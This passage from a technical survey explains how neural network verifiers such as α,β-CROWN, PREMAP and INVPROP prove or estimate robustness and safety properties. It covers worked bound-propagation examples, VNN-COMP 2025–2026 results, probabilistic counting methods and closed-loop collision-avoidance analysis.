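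The last network in the table has 107,496 ReLUs, far more than any complete verifier had handled before. Yet the number of ReLUs is a poor guide to difficulty. Two of the digit networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each. The one trained using provable bounds had an average of 121 undecided neurons per picture, and the verifier took 3.5 seconds. The other, trained on adversarial examples, had 546, and the verifier took 136 seconds. A third network had only 500 ReLUs, but 298 of them were undecided and the average time was 312 seconds. For that network, the verifier could only narrow the adversarial error to between 14% and 31%.

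### Replacing undecided neurons with straight lines

A faster approach gives up the yes-or-no variables. Plotted against s, an undecided ReLU is a bent line, flat up to zero and rising after it. The smallest convex shape that contains this line between l and u is a triangle, described by

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

The four inequalities above also reduce to this triangle when a may be a fraction. With a triangle for every undecided neuron, finding the smallest margin becomes a linear program, which is much easier to solve than the exact problem. Because this is a relaxation, the answer is only a lower bound on the true smallest margin.

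Linear programs are still slow for large networks. CROWN, a method of bound propagation, simplifies the calculation further by using one straight line above each undecided ReLU and one below it. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is h ≥ αs, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN then works backwards:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values.
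2. Replace each undecided h with its lower line if its weight is positive, and with its upper line if its weight is negative. Either replacement can only lower the margin.
3. Substitute the previous layer's values and repeat until only the pixels are left.
4. Set each pixel to the end of its range that makes the result smallest.

For the margin A − B in the invented classifier, h has a negative weight, so its upper line (y − x + 1)/2 takes its place. The margin is then at least

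1.2 − x − (y − x + 1)/2 = 0.7 − x/2 − y/2,

which falls to −0.3 when both pixels are 1. Interval arithmetic would have given −0.8. Both bounds are correct, but neither is high enough to prove that A wins.

For A − C, h has a positive weight, so αs takes its place and the margin is at least

0.5 + (1 − 2α)(x − y).

With α at 0 or 1, the lower bound is −0.5, which doesn't settle the question. Setting α to 0.5 makes the pixel terms cancel and gives a bound of 0.5, which is exact. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can adjust the slopes by following the gradient and stop at any time without risking a false proof. The α in the name α,β-CROWN refers to these optimised slopes.

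Bound propagation is sound but incomplete, and its bounds can be weak on networks that were not trained for it. Tjeng and colleagues compared several incomplete methods with their own exact one, and the best incomplete method proved less than half of the true robustness radius. For a network robust up to ε = 0.1, that would mean proving robustness only up to some value below 0.05.

### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

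The bound of −0.3 on A − B is too low because the upper line allows h to be larger than it is. Splitting on the neuron removes this error. A − B is 1.2 − x if h is off and 1.2 − y if h is on. Both are at least 0.2, so A exceeds B in either case, which completes the proof.

In a larger network, each branch may need further splits, and k levels of splitting can produce up to 2ᵏ branches. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers tighten their bounds again after every split to slow the growth of the tree. A tighter bound can close a branch early and avoid all the splits that would have followed.

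Splitting on a neuron also adds a condition on the pixels. On the branch where h is off, y can't exceed x. A linear program can include this condition, but plain CROWN leaves it out and minimises over the whole box. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to include it without a linear program.

Suppose the verifier had split on h while trying to prove that A beats C. With h off, the margin is 0.5 + x − y. Over the whole square, its smallest value is −0.5, at x = 0 and y = 1, but that picture doesn't belong to this branch. So we add β(y − x) to the margin, where β is zero or more. On this branch y − x is never positive, so the extra term can only lower the margin, and any bound on the sum is also a bound on the margin. The sum is

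0.5 + (1 − β)(x − y).

Setting β = 0 gives the old bound of −0.5. When β = 1, the pixels cancel out and the bound rises to its exact value of 0.5. β is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way in optimisation to turn a condition into a term with an adjustable weight. The verifier gives every split its own β and tunes the βs and the slopes together.

The multipliers can also show that a branch contains no pictures because its conditions contradict one another. Without the multipliers, a verifier might keep splitting such a branch needlessly.

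These computations are mainly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do well, so α,β-CROWN can bound many branches at once. Linear programs are hard to run on such hardware. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs on a common set of photograph queries.

Later versions added more techniques. Two of them, listed by Kaulen and colleagues, use cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation without removing any possible counterexample. For example, if the search has ruled out every counterexample with neurons 3 and 7 both on, the verifier can add a₃ + a₇ ≤ 1 to all the branches still open. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) introduced the technique that helped with the aircraft queries, which cuts away settled parts of the input region. It reuses the linear bounds that CROWN has already computed,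 and tightens the limits on hidden neurons as well as the input region. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, using its own tight limits in the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues.

The method is complete only because the search can continue until a branch has no undecided ReLUs and the bounds take the split conditions into account. Once every ReLU on a branch is fixed, the margin there is linear, and the best multipliers give its exact minimum. Splitting alone would not be enough, because on the branch just described the only neuron that can switch is already fixed, yet without β the bound would stay at −0.5.

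The optimised slopes, cutting planes and large batches make the search faster, but completeness does not depend on them. If the verifier runs out of time, the lowest bound over the remaining branches is still valid.

### Which neuron to split, and which branch to try first

Verifiers rank the undecided neurons to choose a good split. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents branch and bound with the ranking rule as a separate component that a developer can change without affecting the rest of the algorithm.

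BaBSR, a widely used rule, quickly estimates how much splitting on each neuron would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes the bounds that each split would actually give, and keeps the best. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats FSB as a special case of looking ahead in the search and describes it as the best rule available in α,β-CROWN. Marabou, like Reluplex, lets its current candidate solution violate some of the ReLUs, so its best rule instead estimates how much each neuron contributes to the total violation.

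Looking ahead takes time at every split. *Learning to Split* instead trains a splitting rule by reinforcement learning, starting from demonstrations of good choices. It applies to many related queries about one network, such as tests of a classifier on thousands of pictures. The learned rule took less time on average and fewer steps than modern hand-written rules.

Hjort and Rezine instead split the input region with cuts that are not parallel to its sides. This avoids the endless halving that parallel cuts can cause, as in the three-neuron example. In their network, which computes the larger of x and y, one cut along the diagonal x = y fixes the neuron as active or inactive on each side, which is enough to prove that the output is at most 1. On the ACAS Xu networks, their tool needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal. They did not test it on images, and the method is not guaranteed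 to finish.

As with the star-set search, the order in which branches are explored matters when a counterexample exists. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, observe that ordinary branch and bound explores branches in the order they were created. Their verifier, Oliva, starts with the branches that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, based on how many times they have been split and how far their bounds are below zero. In one small example with two open branches, whose bounds are −2 and −1.8, Oliva splits the first and immediately finds a real counterexample.

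Always following the lowest bound can mislead a search, so a second version of Oliva sometimes chooses less promising branches, and does so less often over time. Across 690 queries, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing methods on digits and up to 80 times faster on photographs. The largest gains came mainly from queries with a counterexample.

### The annual competition

Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers each year at VNN-COMP. The organisers run every entry on rented machines of equal cost. Anyone may propose a benchmark, which is a set of related queries whose time limits can total up to about six hours. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the entrants make up the regular track, and the rest form an extended track.

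A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. The best entry on each benchmark then scores 100 and the others a proportion of that, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. Speed doesn't affect the score as long as the answer arrives within the time limit.

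Kaulen and colleagues report the 2025 results, and Ladner and colleagues report the 2026 results. The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries. The table shows that year's top six verifiers.

| Verifier | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 (of 2,400) | Queries solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Not entered | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
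| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |

α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with the maximum score of 600. The penalty for wrong answers can outweigh a lead in solved queries. On a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 queries and got the last one wrong, which left it with 440 points. Vibecheck solved only 53 but made no mistakes, and won with 530. NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers were all on two benchmarks, and it scored zero on both.

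The next table covers the main image benchmarks. The middle columns are for α,β-CROWN, and the last column is the total number of wrong answers from all entrants.

| Benchmark | Queries | Proved | Violated | Unsolved | Solved by Vibecheck | Wrong answers, all entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 158 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 178 | 0 |
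| CORA (digits, house numbers, photographs) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 | 152 | 89 |
| Networks trained for provable robustness | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 33 | 3 |
| VGG-16 (large photographs) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 111 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 22 | 0 |
| Camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 | 99 | 4 |
| Sheared digits | 72 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 72 | 15 |

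A new verifier, Agate, gave 104 of these 111 wrong answers. The verifier ACT gave the other seven, all on the sheared digits. Agate's developer traced its poor result partly to a late bug that spoiled the counterexamples it reported.

These percentages come from benchmarks that favoured hard queries. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, the organisers removed pictures that basic bound propagation could already verify. For the networks trained for provable robustness, they included many queries that α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds to solve or had failed to solve. On the complete test sets of those networks, α,β-CROWN had left only 5% of 60,000 queries unsolved, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

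On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported that the property held for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. This score is very weak evidence that ACT's answers were correct, though they may be. The benchmark's makers had removed every picture for which an attack found a counterexample, so a program that answered "holds" every time, without any analysis, would have got the same score. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

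### How large a network can be

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its 18 queries allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all of them. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 within the limit of about 20 minutes each. It probably succeeded because the regions were small, since a region that leaves most neurons fixed is easy to analyse even in a large network.

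Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are much harder to verify. Besides using ReLUs, they multiply computed values together and apply a smooth function called softmax, and neither operation splits into a few linear pieces. The two vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries unsolved.

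The largest language models with public weights now have a trillion parameters or more. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. No verifier comes close to proving which output is highest throughout a useful region of such a model's inputs.

Verifiers can check a small network attached to a language model. In one competition benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with a single layer of 128 ReLUs decides whether, for instance, the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The input region is the smallest box that contains the lists for many rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 queries and found that the classifier failed on 662 of them. The proofs for the other 418 cover only the classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers,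 so a new rewording could still fall outside the box.

### Is a small box around one picture worth proving?

Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) object in *DeepSafe* that checking around a few individual inputs gives only very limited guarantees. The box contains pictures that look almost the same as the original but leaves out many ordinary changes. Moving a white digit one pixel to the left on a black background can change the pixels along its edges from 0 to 1, ten times the limit at ε = 0.1. A slight rotation or a shadow has a similar effect. Tjeng and colleagues also consider it an open research problem to determine which changes keep a picture recognisably the same.

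The obvious remedy, requiring any two pictures within ε of each other to get the same label, would rule out every useful classifier. The label has to change somewhere between the pictures of a 3 and the pictures of an 8, and two almost identical pictures on either side of that change rightly get different labels.

*DeepSafe* therefore looks for larger regions that stay away from such boundaries. It groups the labelled examples by similarity, starting with as many groups as there are labels, and keeps dividing any group with mixed labels until every group has a single label. A verifier then checks the region around each group, one rival class at a time.

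Checking each rival class separately is useful even if the network is not fully robust. A car's vision system, for example, might need a guarantee that it never mistakes a green light for a red one, while confusing green with yellow may be tolerable. On digits and on an ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues found some regions that were safe against every rival and others safe only against particular ones. The method's weakness is that it assumes all inputs in a region should have the same label. The examples suggest this but can't prove it, so a person still has to judge whether a counterexample is a mistake.

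Another reply is to define the region by a realistic change instead of a limit on each pixel. The competition has two benchmarks of this kind. One uses calculations of how each pixel of an indoor scene can vary as the camera moves or turns. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 queries, but the movements are unrealistically small, on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

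For the sheared digits, a second network produces slanted versions of a digit from a short list of numbers and feeds them to the classifier. The verifier treats the two as one network and varies only the numbers in the list. This covers changes that would not fit within a small range around each pixel's value. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 queries. The proofs apply only to slanted digits that the second network can produce, and real handwriting may slant in other ways.

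A local proof applies only to the area around one tested picture, but the share of test pictures with a proof is a good estimate of the share for new pictures from the same source. In the exact results for digits at ε = 0.1, the network was robust at 95.6% of 10,000 test pictures. For new digits collected in the same way, the sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points. The estimate fails if the new pictures come from a different source, such as another camera. A system could also run the verifier on each new picture as it arrives. This would show whether the label is stable, but not whether it is correct, and it would take seconds, while the classifier takes a fraction of a second.

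Training can raise the share of pictures with a proof. Adversarial training uses the worst pictures an attack can find, which may not be the worst that exist. Certified training instead minimises a proven upper bound on the worst error in the box. This can also leave fewer neurons undecided and make verification easier, as it did for the two digit classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs.

Training in this way lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Ladner and colleagues give figures for recent networks trained like this on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, one network labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly and was provably robust on 66.0% of them. At 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, a network of the same design labelled 57.2% correctly and was provably robust on 35.5%.

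Slow verification also makes it hard to compare such networks. At ε = 2/255, the verifier proved a wider version robust at 60.3% of the pictures but ran out of time on another 14.3%, so the true share could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. For the narrower network, with 6.6% unsolved, the range is 66.0% to 72.6%, so either network could be more robust.

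## What share of an input region goes to one output

The percentages for image classifiers count test pictures. One can also take a single region and ask how much of it goes to each output. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with their parking-lot classifier. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, run from 0 to 2, and lot 1 is the quarter of the square where both are at most 1. The network has two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs, and it chooses lot 1 where

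y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0, y₁ − y₃ ≥ 0 and y₁ − y₄ ≥ 0.

Listing the linear pieces is impractical for larger networks, so PREMAP approximates this set with two simpler ones. The inner approximation contains only positions that certainly go to lot 1, and the outer approximation contains every position that might go there. The true share lies between the shares of these two sets.

### Two polygons from linear bounds

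PREMAP starts from the same linear bounds as CROWN but skips the last step, which sets every input to its worst value. Each bound therefore remains a function of the input. For the parking network, two of the three lower bounds are

y₁ − y₂ ≥ −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98
y₁ − y₃ ≥ 0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63.

The margin is zero or more wherever the right-hand side is. Each bound therefore defines a half-plane where lot 1 is certain to score at least as high as one rival. The inner approximation is the part of the square inside all three half-planes.

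The upper bounds give the outer approximation, because lot 1 cannot win where the upper bound on any margin is negative:

y₁ − y₂ ≤ −12.23x₁ − x₂ + 15.18
y₁ − y₃ ≤ −0.01x₁ − x₂ + 1.18
y₁ − y₄ ≤ −1.06x₁ − x₂ + 2.24.

At (0.5, 1.5), the second upper bound is −0.325, so the network does not choose lot 1 there. At (0.9, 0.5), all three upper bounds are positive, but the first lower bound is about −0.23, so the position is still undecided. The outer polygon has an area of about 1.39, which means lot 1 gets at most 35% of the square.

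Such bounds can be useful even when they don't answer the yes-or-no question. In the invented two-pixel classifier, CROWN's lower bound on A − B, 0.7 − x/2 − y/2, is negative at one corner but zero or more wherever x + y is at most 1.4. Since A also beats C everywhere, A must score highest, or tie, on at least 82% of the square.

### Refining where the gap is largest

The first pair of polygons is usually rough. PREMAP improves it by splitting the region:

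1. For each part of the region, estimate the difference in volume between the true set and its approximation by running the network on random points.
2. Take the part with the largest difference and split it in two.
3. Compute new linear bounds for both halves. Adjust their slopes to make the inner approximation as large as possible, or the outer one as small as possible.
4. Stop when the approximation is close enough or the time runs out. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

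The user can stop at any time and still have a valid approximation, because every polytope (the equivalent of a polygon for any number of inputs) comes from proven bounds. The random points only help choose the splits and slopes.

A robustness verifier focuses on the worst input, however small the area around it, and PREMAP on volume. When the network has few inputs, PREMAP tries halving the range of each one and keeps the best split. Early on, the inner approximation is often empty after every possible split, so PREMAP measures how close the random points come to satisfying the bounds instead of comparing volumes. On three control tasks, this cut the computing time for inner approximations by 51% on average. When the network has many inputs, PREMAP splits on neurons instead, preferably one that is on in about half of the region.

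*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) presented the first version, which mainly built inner approximations. Zhang and colleagues' journal version, published in July 2025, added a full method for outer approximations, the improved choice of splits and the multipliers from β-CROWN.

### Assuming the answer to tighten the bounds

An outer approximation only has to include the inputs that satisfy the output condition, so a program can assume that condition while computing its bounds. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, an algorithm that uses this assumption to bound the hidden neurons as well as the inputs.

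The three-neuron network shows why this helps. Output y₂ wins or ties where

h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃ ≤ 1.

None of the three values can be negative, so h₂ and h₃ are at most 0.5. Therefore x₁ and x₂ are also at most 0.5, whereas the input limits alone would allow them to reach 1. The resulting outer box has an area of 2.25, compared with 1.96 for the exact set.

INVPROP finds such limits with a multiplier γ ≥ 0, much as β-CROWN does for splits. Let m be the margin y₁ − y₂, which is zero or less on the inputs of interest. To find an upper limit on x₁, INVPROP computes a lower bound on −x₁ + γm. Since γm is zero or less on the inputs of interest, this is also a lower bound on −x₁ there. In this network, m is at least 2x₁ − 1. With γ = 0.5, x₁ cancels out and the bound is −0.5, so x₁ is at most 0.5.

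In INVPROP, the limits on each neuron depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so it goes through the network repeatedly, using each improved limit to tighten the others. If it does this for every layer, the amount of computation grows with the square of the network's depth, rather than in proportion to the depth as in ordinary bound propagation.

Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a classifier with two ordinary classes and a third output for unfamiliar inputs. They wanted to enclose all the inputs where the output for one of the ordinary classes exceeds the third output. In 3.8 seconds, INVPROP produced a convex shape with 4.39 times the area of the true set, which is not convex. Dividing the input space into quadrants reduced the ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds. A mixed-integer solver without this division needed 1,562 seconds to reach 1.47.

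The same idea speeds up existence queries, because a search for a counterexample can assume the output condition that a counterexample must meet. On 116 hard queries about an object detector with 167,000 neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 48 properties by itself and six more with INVPROP.

An outer approximation of one output's decision region gives only an upper limit on that output's share of the input region. For a lower limit, one can enclose the inputs where each rival output exceeds the chosen one and subtract these enclosures from the input region. Zhang and colleagues used INVPROP this way when they compared it with PREMAP.

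### How close the approximations come

The table shows PREMAP's results. Coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true set, so it is below 100% for an inner approximation and above 100% for an outer one. The targets were 90% and 110% for the first two tasks, and 75% and 125% for the rest. For the three control tasks, the table gives the widest region tested.

| Task | Inputs | Inner: polytopes | Inner: coverage | Inner: seconds | Outer: polytopes | Outer: coverage | Outer: seconds |
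|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lots (average of four) | 2 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 | 4 | 108.1% | 1.1 |
| Vertical collision avoidance (average of nine networks) | 4, one fixed | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 | 1 | 104.1% | 1.0 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 66 | 75.5% | 30.6 | 22 | 124.6% | 11.5 |
| Landing on the moon | 8 | 97 | 75.1% | 76.2 | 90 | 124.9% | 72.3 |
| Rejoining a lead aircraft | 8 | 677 | 75.0% | 589.9 | 43 | 124.4% | 41.5 |
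| Digits, ε = 0.08 | 784 | 290 | 75.1% | 218.5 | – | – | – |

On the parking task, INVPROP took 2.4 seconds for an inner approximation with 90.9% coverage and 0.8 seconds for an outer one with 105.9%. Matoba and Fleuret's exact method took 3,175 seconds and returned 13 polygons on average. For vertical collision avoidance, the exact method took 6,363 seconds and returned 131 polytopes.

These times overstate how hard it is to compute exact preimages on such small problems. The parking network that was timed has one hidden layer of 20 neurons, so it has at most 211 linear pieces, whereas SyReNN mapped slices with more than 30,000 pieces in seconds. Approximation is easier to justify for the tasks with more inputs, where the number of pieces can be very large.

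Even there, the work increases quickly with the size of the region. For the digit classifier, PREMAP needed 40 polytopes at ε = 0.07, 290 at 0.08 and 563 at 0.09. When a patch of 4 × 4 pixels in the centre of the picture could change to anything, it reached its iteration limit with only 42.7% coverage.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers. Its version, PREMAP2, is at least ten times faster on control tasks. On the harder patch problems, it finishes about three times as many cases within the time limit.

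All the coverage figures are sampling estimates, which matters most when they are close to 100%. For one digit at ε = 0.04, α,β-CROWN could not determine within its 300-second limit whether the network was robust. PREMAP took 3 seconds to produce two polytopes that appeared to cover the whole region. This is strong evidence that failures are rare there, but it does not prove that there are none, because the random points could have missed a small gap between the polytopes and the edge of the region.

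### Proving that an output gets at least 90%

Zhang and colleagues also use the inner approximation to prove claims such as "at least 90% of the region goes to this output". Its polytopes do not overlap, so the program can add up their volumes. If the total reaches the required proportion p of the region, the claim is true. If the program has fixed every neuron on every branch and the total is still too small, the claim is false. If it reaches its iteration limit first, it returns "unknown".

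With neuron splitting and no iteration limit, this procedure is sound and complete for ReLU networks, because once every neuron is fixed, the linear bounds are exact and the inner approximation is the true set. With input splitting, the procedure is sound but may never refute a false claim. In the three-neuron network, for example, y₁ is the largest output on 49/96 of the square, or about 51%. If the claim is "at least 52%", the inner approximation can approach 51% without ever showing that 52% is impossible. An outer approximation would refute the claim as soon as its share fell below 52%.

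The proof of soundness assumes exact volumes, which take a lot of computation when there are many inputs. A program that estimates the volumes by sampling can only show that the claim is probably true.

In one test of vertical collision avoidance, the intruder is below the ownship and descending while the ownship flies level or climbs. The aircraft are not getting closer vertically, so "clear of conflict" is the right advisory. PREMAP proved in 5.6 seconds that this advisory has the highest score on at least 90.8% of the region. It stopped there because the target was 90%, so the advisory on the remaining 9.2% could be right or wrong. Proving a 90% share for the correct action took 12 seconds in the cart-pole task and 429 seconds in the moon-landing task.

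### Counting the violations

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, ask how many inputs violate a property. To make the number finite, they count only inputs on a grid, such as those with two decimal places. The violation rate is the fraction of grid inputs that violate the property.

The exact method needs only a verifier that answers existence queries. For each box, it checks whether any input violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If the first query returns UNSAT, the box has no violations, and if the second does, every input in the box is a violation. If both return SAT, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the queries on each half. In an example with two input variables, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, it finds that 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs violate the property, or 87.7%.

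Counting is harder than the existence query because one match is not enough. The formula from the NP-completeness proof,

(p or q or not r) and (not p or not q or r),

is true for six of the eight combinations of true and false. A solver can stop at the first of these, but a counter has to account for all six. When a program translates the formula into a network, each of the six combinations becomes one matching input. Counting those inputs therefore also counts the solutions of the formula, which is a #P-complete problem. Counting can be hard even when finding a match is easy. If every clause has only two terms, fast methods can find a solution, but counting the solutions is still #P-complete.

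The exact method took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. Marzari and colleagues therefore propose an estimate called CountingProVe:

1. Cut the box so that about half of a sample of violations lies on each side, and keep one side at random.
2. Repeat this s times, until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count.
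3. Multiply the count by 2ˢ, then divide by 2^β as a safety margin.

Each violation has a 1 in 2ˢ chance of being in the final box, wherever the cuts are, so the estimate would be correct on average without the safety margin. With the margin, Markov's inequality limits the chance that a single run gives too high a number to 2^(−β). The lowest of t runs is too high only if all of them are, which has a probability of at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 0.8%. The lowest result is therefore a lower limit on the violation rate with more than 99% confidence. Counting the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper limit in the same way. (The confidence that both limits hold at once is about 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% that Marzari and colleagues state.)

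CountingProVe computed an interval for the violation rate of property 2 ("clear of conflict" does not score worst) on each of 34 ACAS Xu networks. For network N₂,₇, the interval was 2.35% to 5.22%. The intervals averaged 2.83 percentage points wide, and each took about four hours to compute.

Ordinary random sampling gives an equally narrow interval much faster. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, about 13,000 random inputs are enough for this width at 99% confidence. This number does not depend on how many inputs the network has, and a computer can run a 300-neuron network 13,000 times in about a second. CountingProVe's intervals are also too wide to show which network is safest, one of the uses Marzari and colleagues suggest for the count, because each of the 34 intervals overlaps all the others.

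An estimate also cannot replace an existence query. For N₃,₃, the interval runs from 0 to 2.54%, so it is unclear whether the network violates the property at all. α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that there is no violation.

### What clean samples show about a tiny area

Suppose n random inputs from a region all go to the expected output. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, use a rule from 1942 to work out what this shows. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a share R of the region goes to that output if

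n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

If the true share were below R, the chance of n clean samples in a row would be less than Rⁿ, which is at most δ.

Suppose the parking network is right everywhere in lot 1 except in a patch 0.001 wide and 0.001 high, which fills a millionth of the lot.

| Random inputs | Chance that all miss the patch | If all are clean, violations fill less than (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
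| 10,000 | 99% | 0.046% of the lot |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.00046% of the lot |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0.000046% of the lot |

After 10,000 samples with no violations, a tester can say that violations probably fill less than 0.046% of the input region, but the test has almost certainly missed the patch where they occur. More samples lower this limit, but never to zero.

The 99% describes the test, not this particular network. At most 1% of networks whose violations fill more of the input region than the stated limit would pass.

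Marzari and colleagues use the rule to build an approximate map of a decision region. Their program, RF-ProVe, trains decision trees on random inputs, and the trees divide the region into boxes. It keeps a box if n new samples from it all go to the chosen output. Unlike PREMAP's inner approximation, the map may include some inputs that go to another output, but the method aims to keep their share small. If a box already contains n suitable training samples, RF-ProVe accepts it without drawing new ones. This weakens the guarantee because training selected the box based on those samples' outputs, so they are not an independent test of it.

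The more boxes a program accepts, the more likely it is that at least one of them is worse than it appears. The method in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* allows for this by testing each box more strictly. To have 99% confidence in 100 boxes at once, it needs only about twice as many samples per box as it would for one box alone.

### When some inputs are more common than others

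A share of the volume is a probability only if every part of the region is equally likely. Suppose an advisory is right everywhere in the outer 90% of a region and in a tenth of the remaining 10%, where the aircraft are close together. It is right in 91% of the volume. But if half of real encounters happen at close range, it is right in only 55% of them.

The violating share of a region can still bound the probability of a violation if the inputs aren't too unevenly distributed. If no part of the region is more than three times as likely as its volume suggests, the probability of a violation is at most three times the violating share. Without such a limit, even a violating share of 0.001% could include the most common input. The share also depends on the choice of region, since doubling the region's size by adding only non-violating inputs halves the share without making the system safer.

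Volume can be especially misleading when there are many inputs. If the allowed change to each of a digit's 784 pixels increases from 0.06 to 0.07, the volume of the box grows by a factor of about 10⁵², so a network could mislabel every picture in the smaller box and still be right on more than 99.99% of the larger one. A high share of correct labels also offers little protection from an attacker, who does not choose pictures at random.

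If the distribution of the inputs is known, a program can measure probability instead of volume. PREMAP2 allows this. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability of a safe output. The method uses samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs to decide how to divide the region, and it refines the parts with the most probability first. The lower limit is the total probability of the parts proven safe, and the upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of the parts proven unsafe.

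However, engineers often know how each input varies but not how the inputs vary together. Suppose two inputs are each high half of the time, and the network fails only when both are high. It fails 25% of the time if the inputs are independent, 50% if they are always high together, and 0% if they are never high together. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes how to carry this uncertainty through a network and obtain sound limits on the probability that a property holds. The method has not yet been implemented, so its speed and the width of its limits on real networks are unknown.

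## Collision avoidance over a whole encounter: the comparison repeated in time

Property 3, which holds on 42 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, says that "clear of conflict" never has the best score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Yet Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found encounters in which an aircraft that follows these networks' advice comes within 500 feet of an intruder at the same altitude. Both results can be true because the property concerns a single decision, while an encounter can involve more than a hundred, one every second. After each decision the aircraft moves, and the system runs a network again on the new positions. The latest advisory also determines which network runs next. A left turn followed a few seconds later by a right turn can put the aircraft back on its old course, even though each turn may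 be reasonable when it is advised.

Engineers call an analysis of the network alone "open-loop" and an analysis of the network together with the moving aircraft "closed-loop". To prove that aircraft stay apart, one can either look for a condition on single decisions that guarantees the whole encounter is safe, or follow the aircraft step by step.

### Advisories that leave a way out

VerticalCAS is a simplified system, loosely based on an early prototype for airliners, that tells a pilot to climb or descend. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, built it and checked it with a condition on single decisions. The system gives the highest-scoring of nine advisories, which range from "clear of conflict" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute". It has a separate network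 for each previous advisory, with six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs. The inputs are the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship (h), the climb rates of both aircraft, and the number of seconds until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally (τ). If they are also within 100 feet vertically at that point, they have a near midair collision.

An advisory is safe if the ownship can follow it for the rest of the encounter without a near collision. Suppose the ownship is climbing at a rate v and accelerates at a rate a until it reaches the required climb rate w. After t seconds, once it has reached w, it has risen by

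wt − (w − v)²/(2a).

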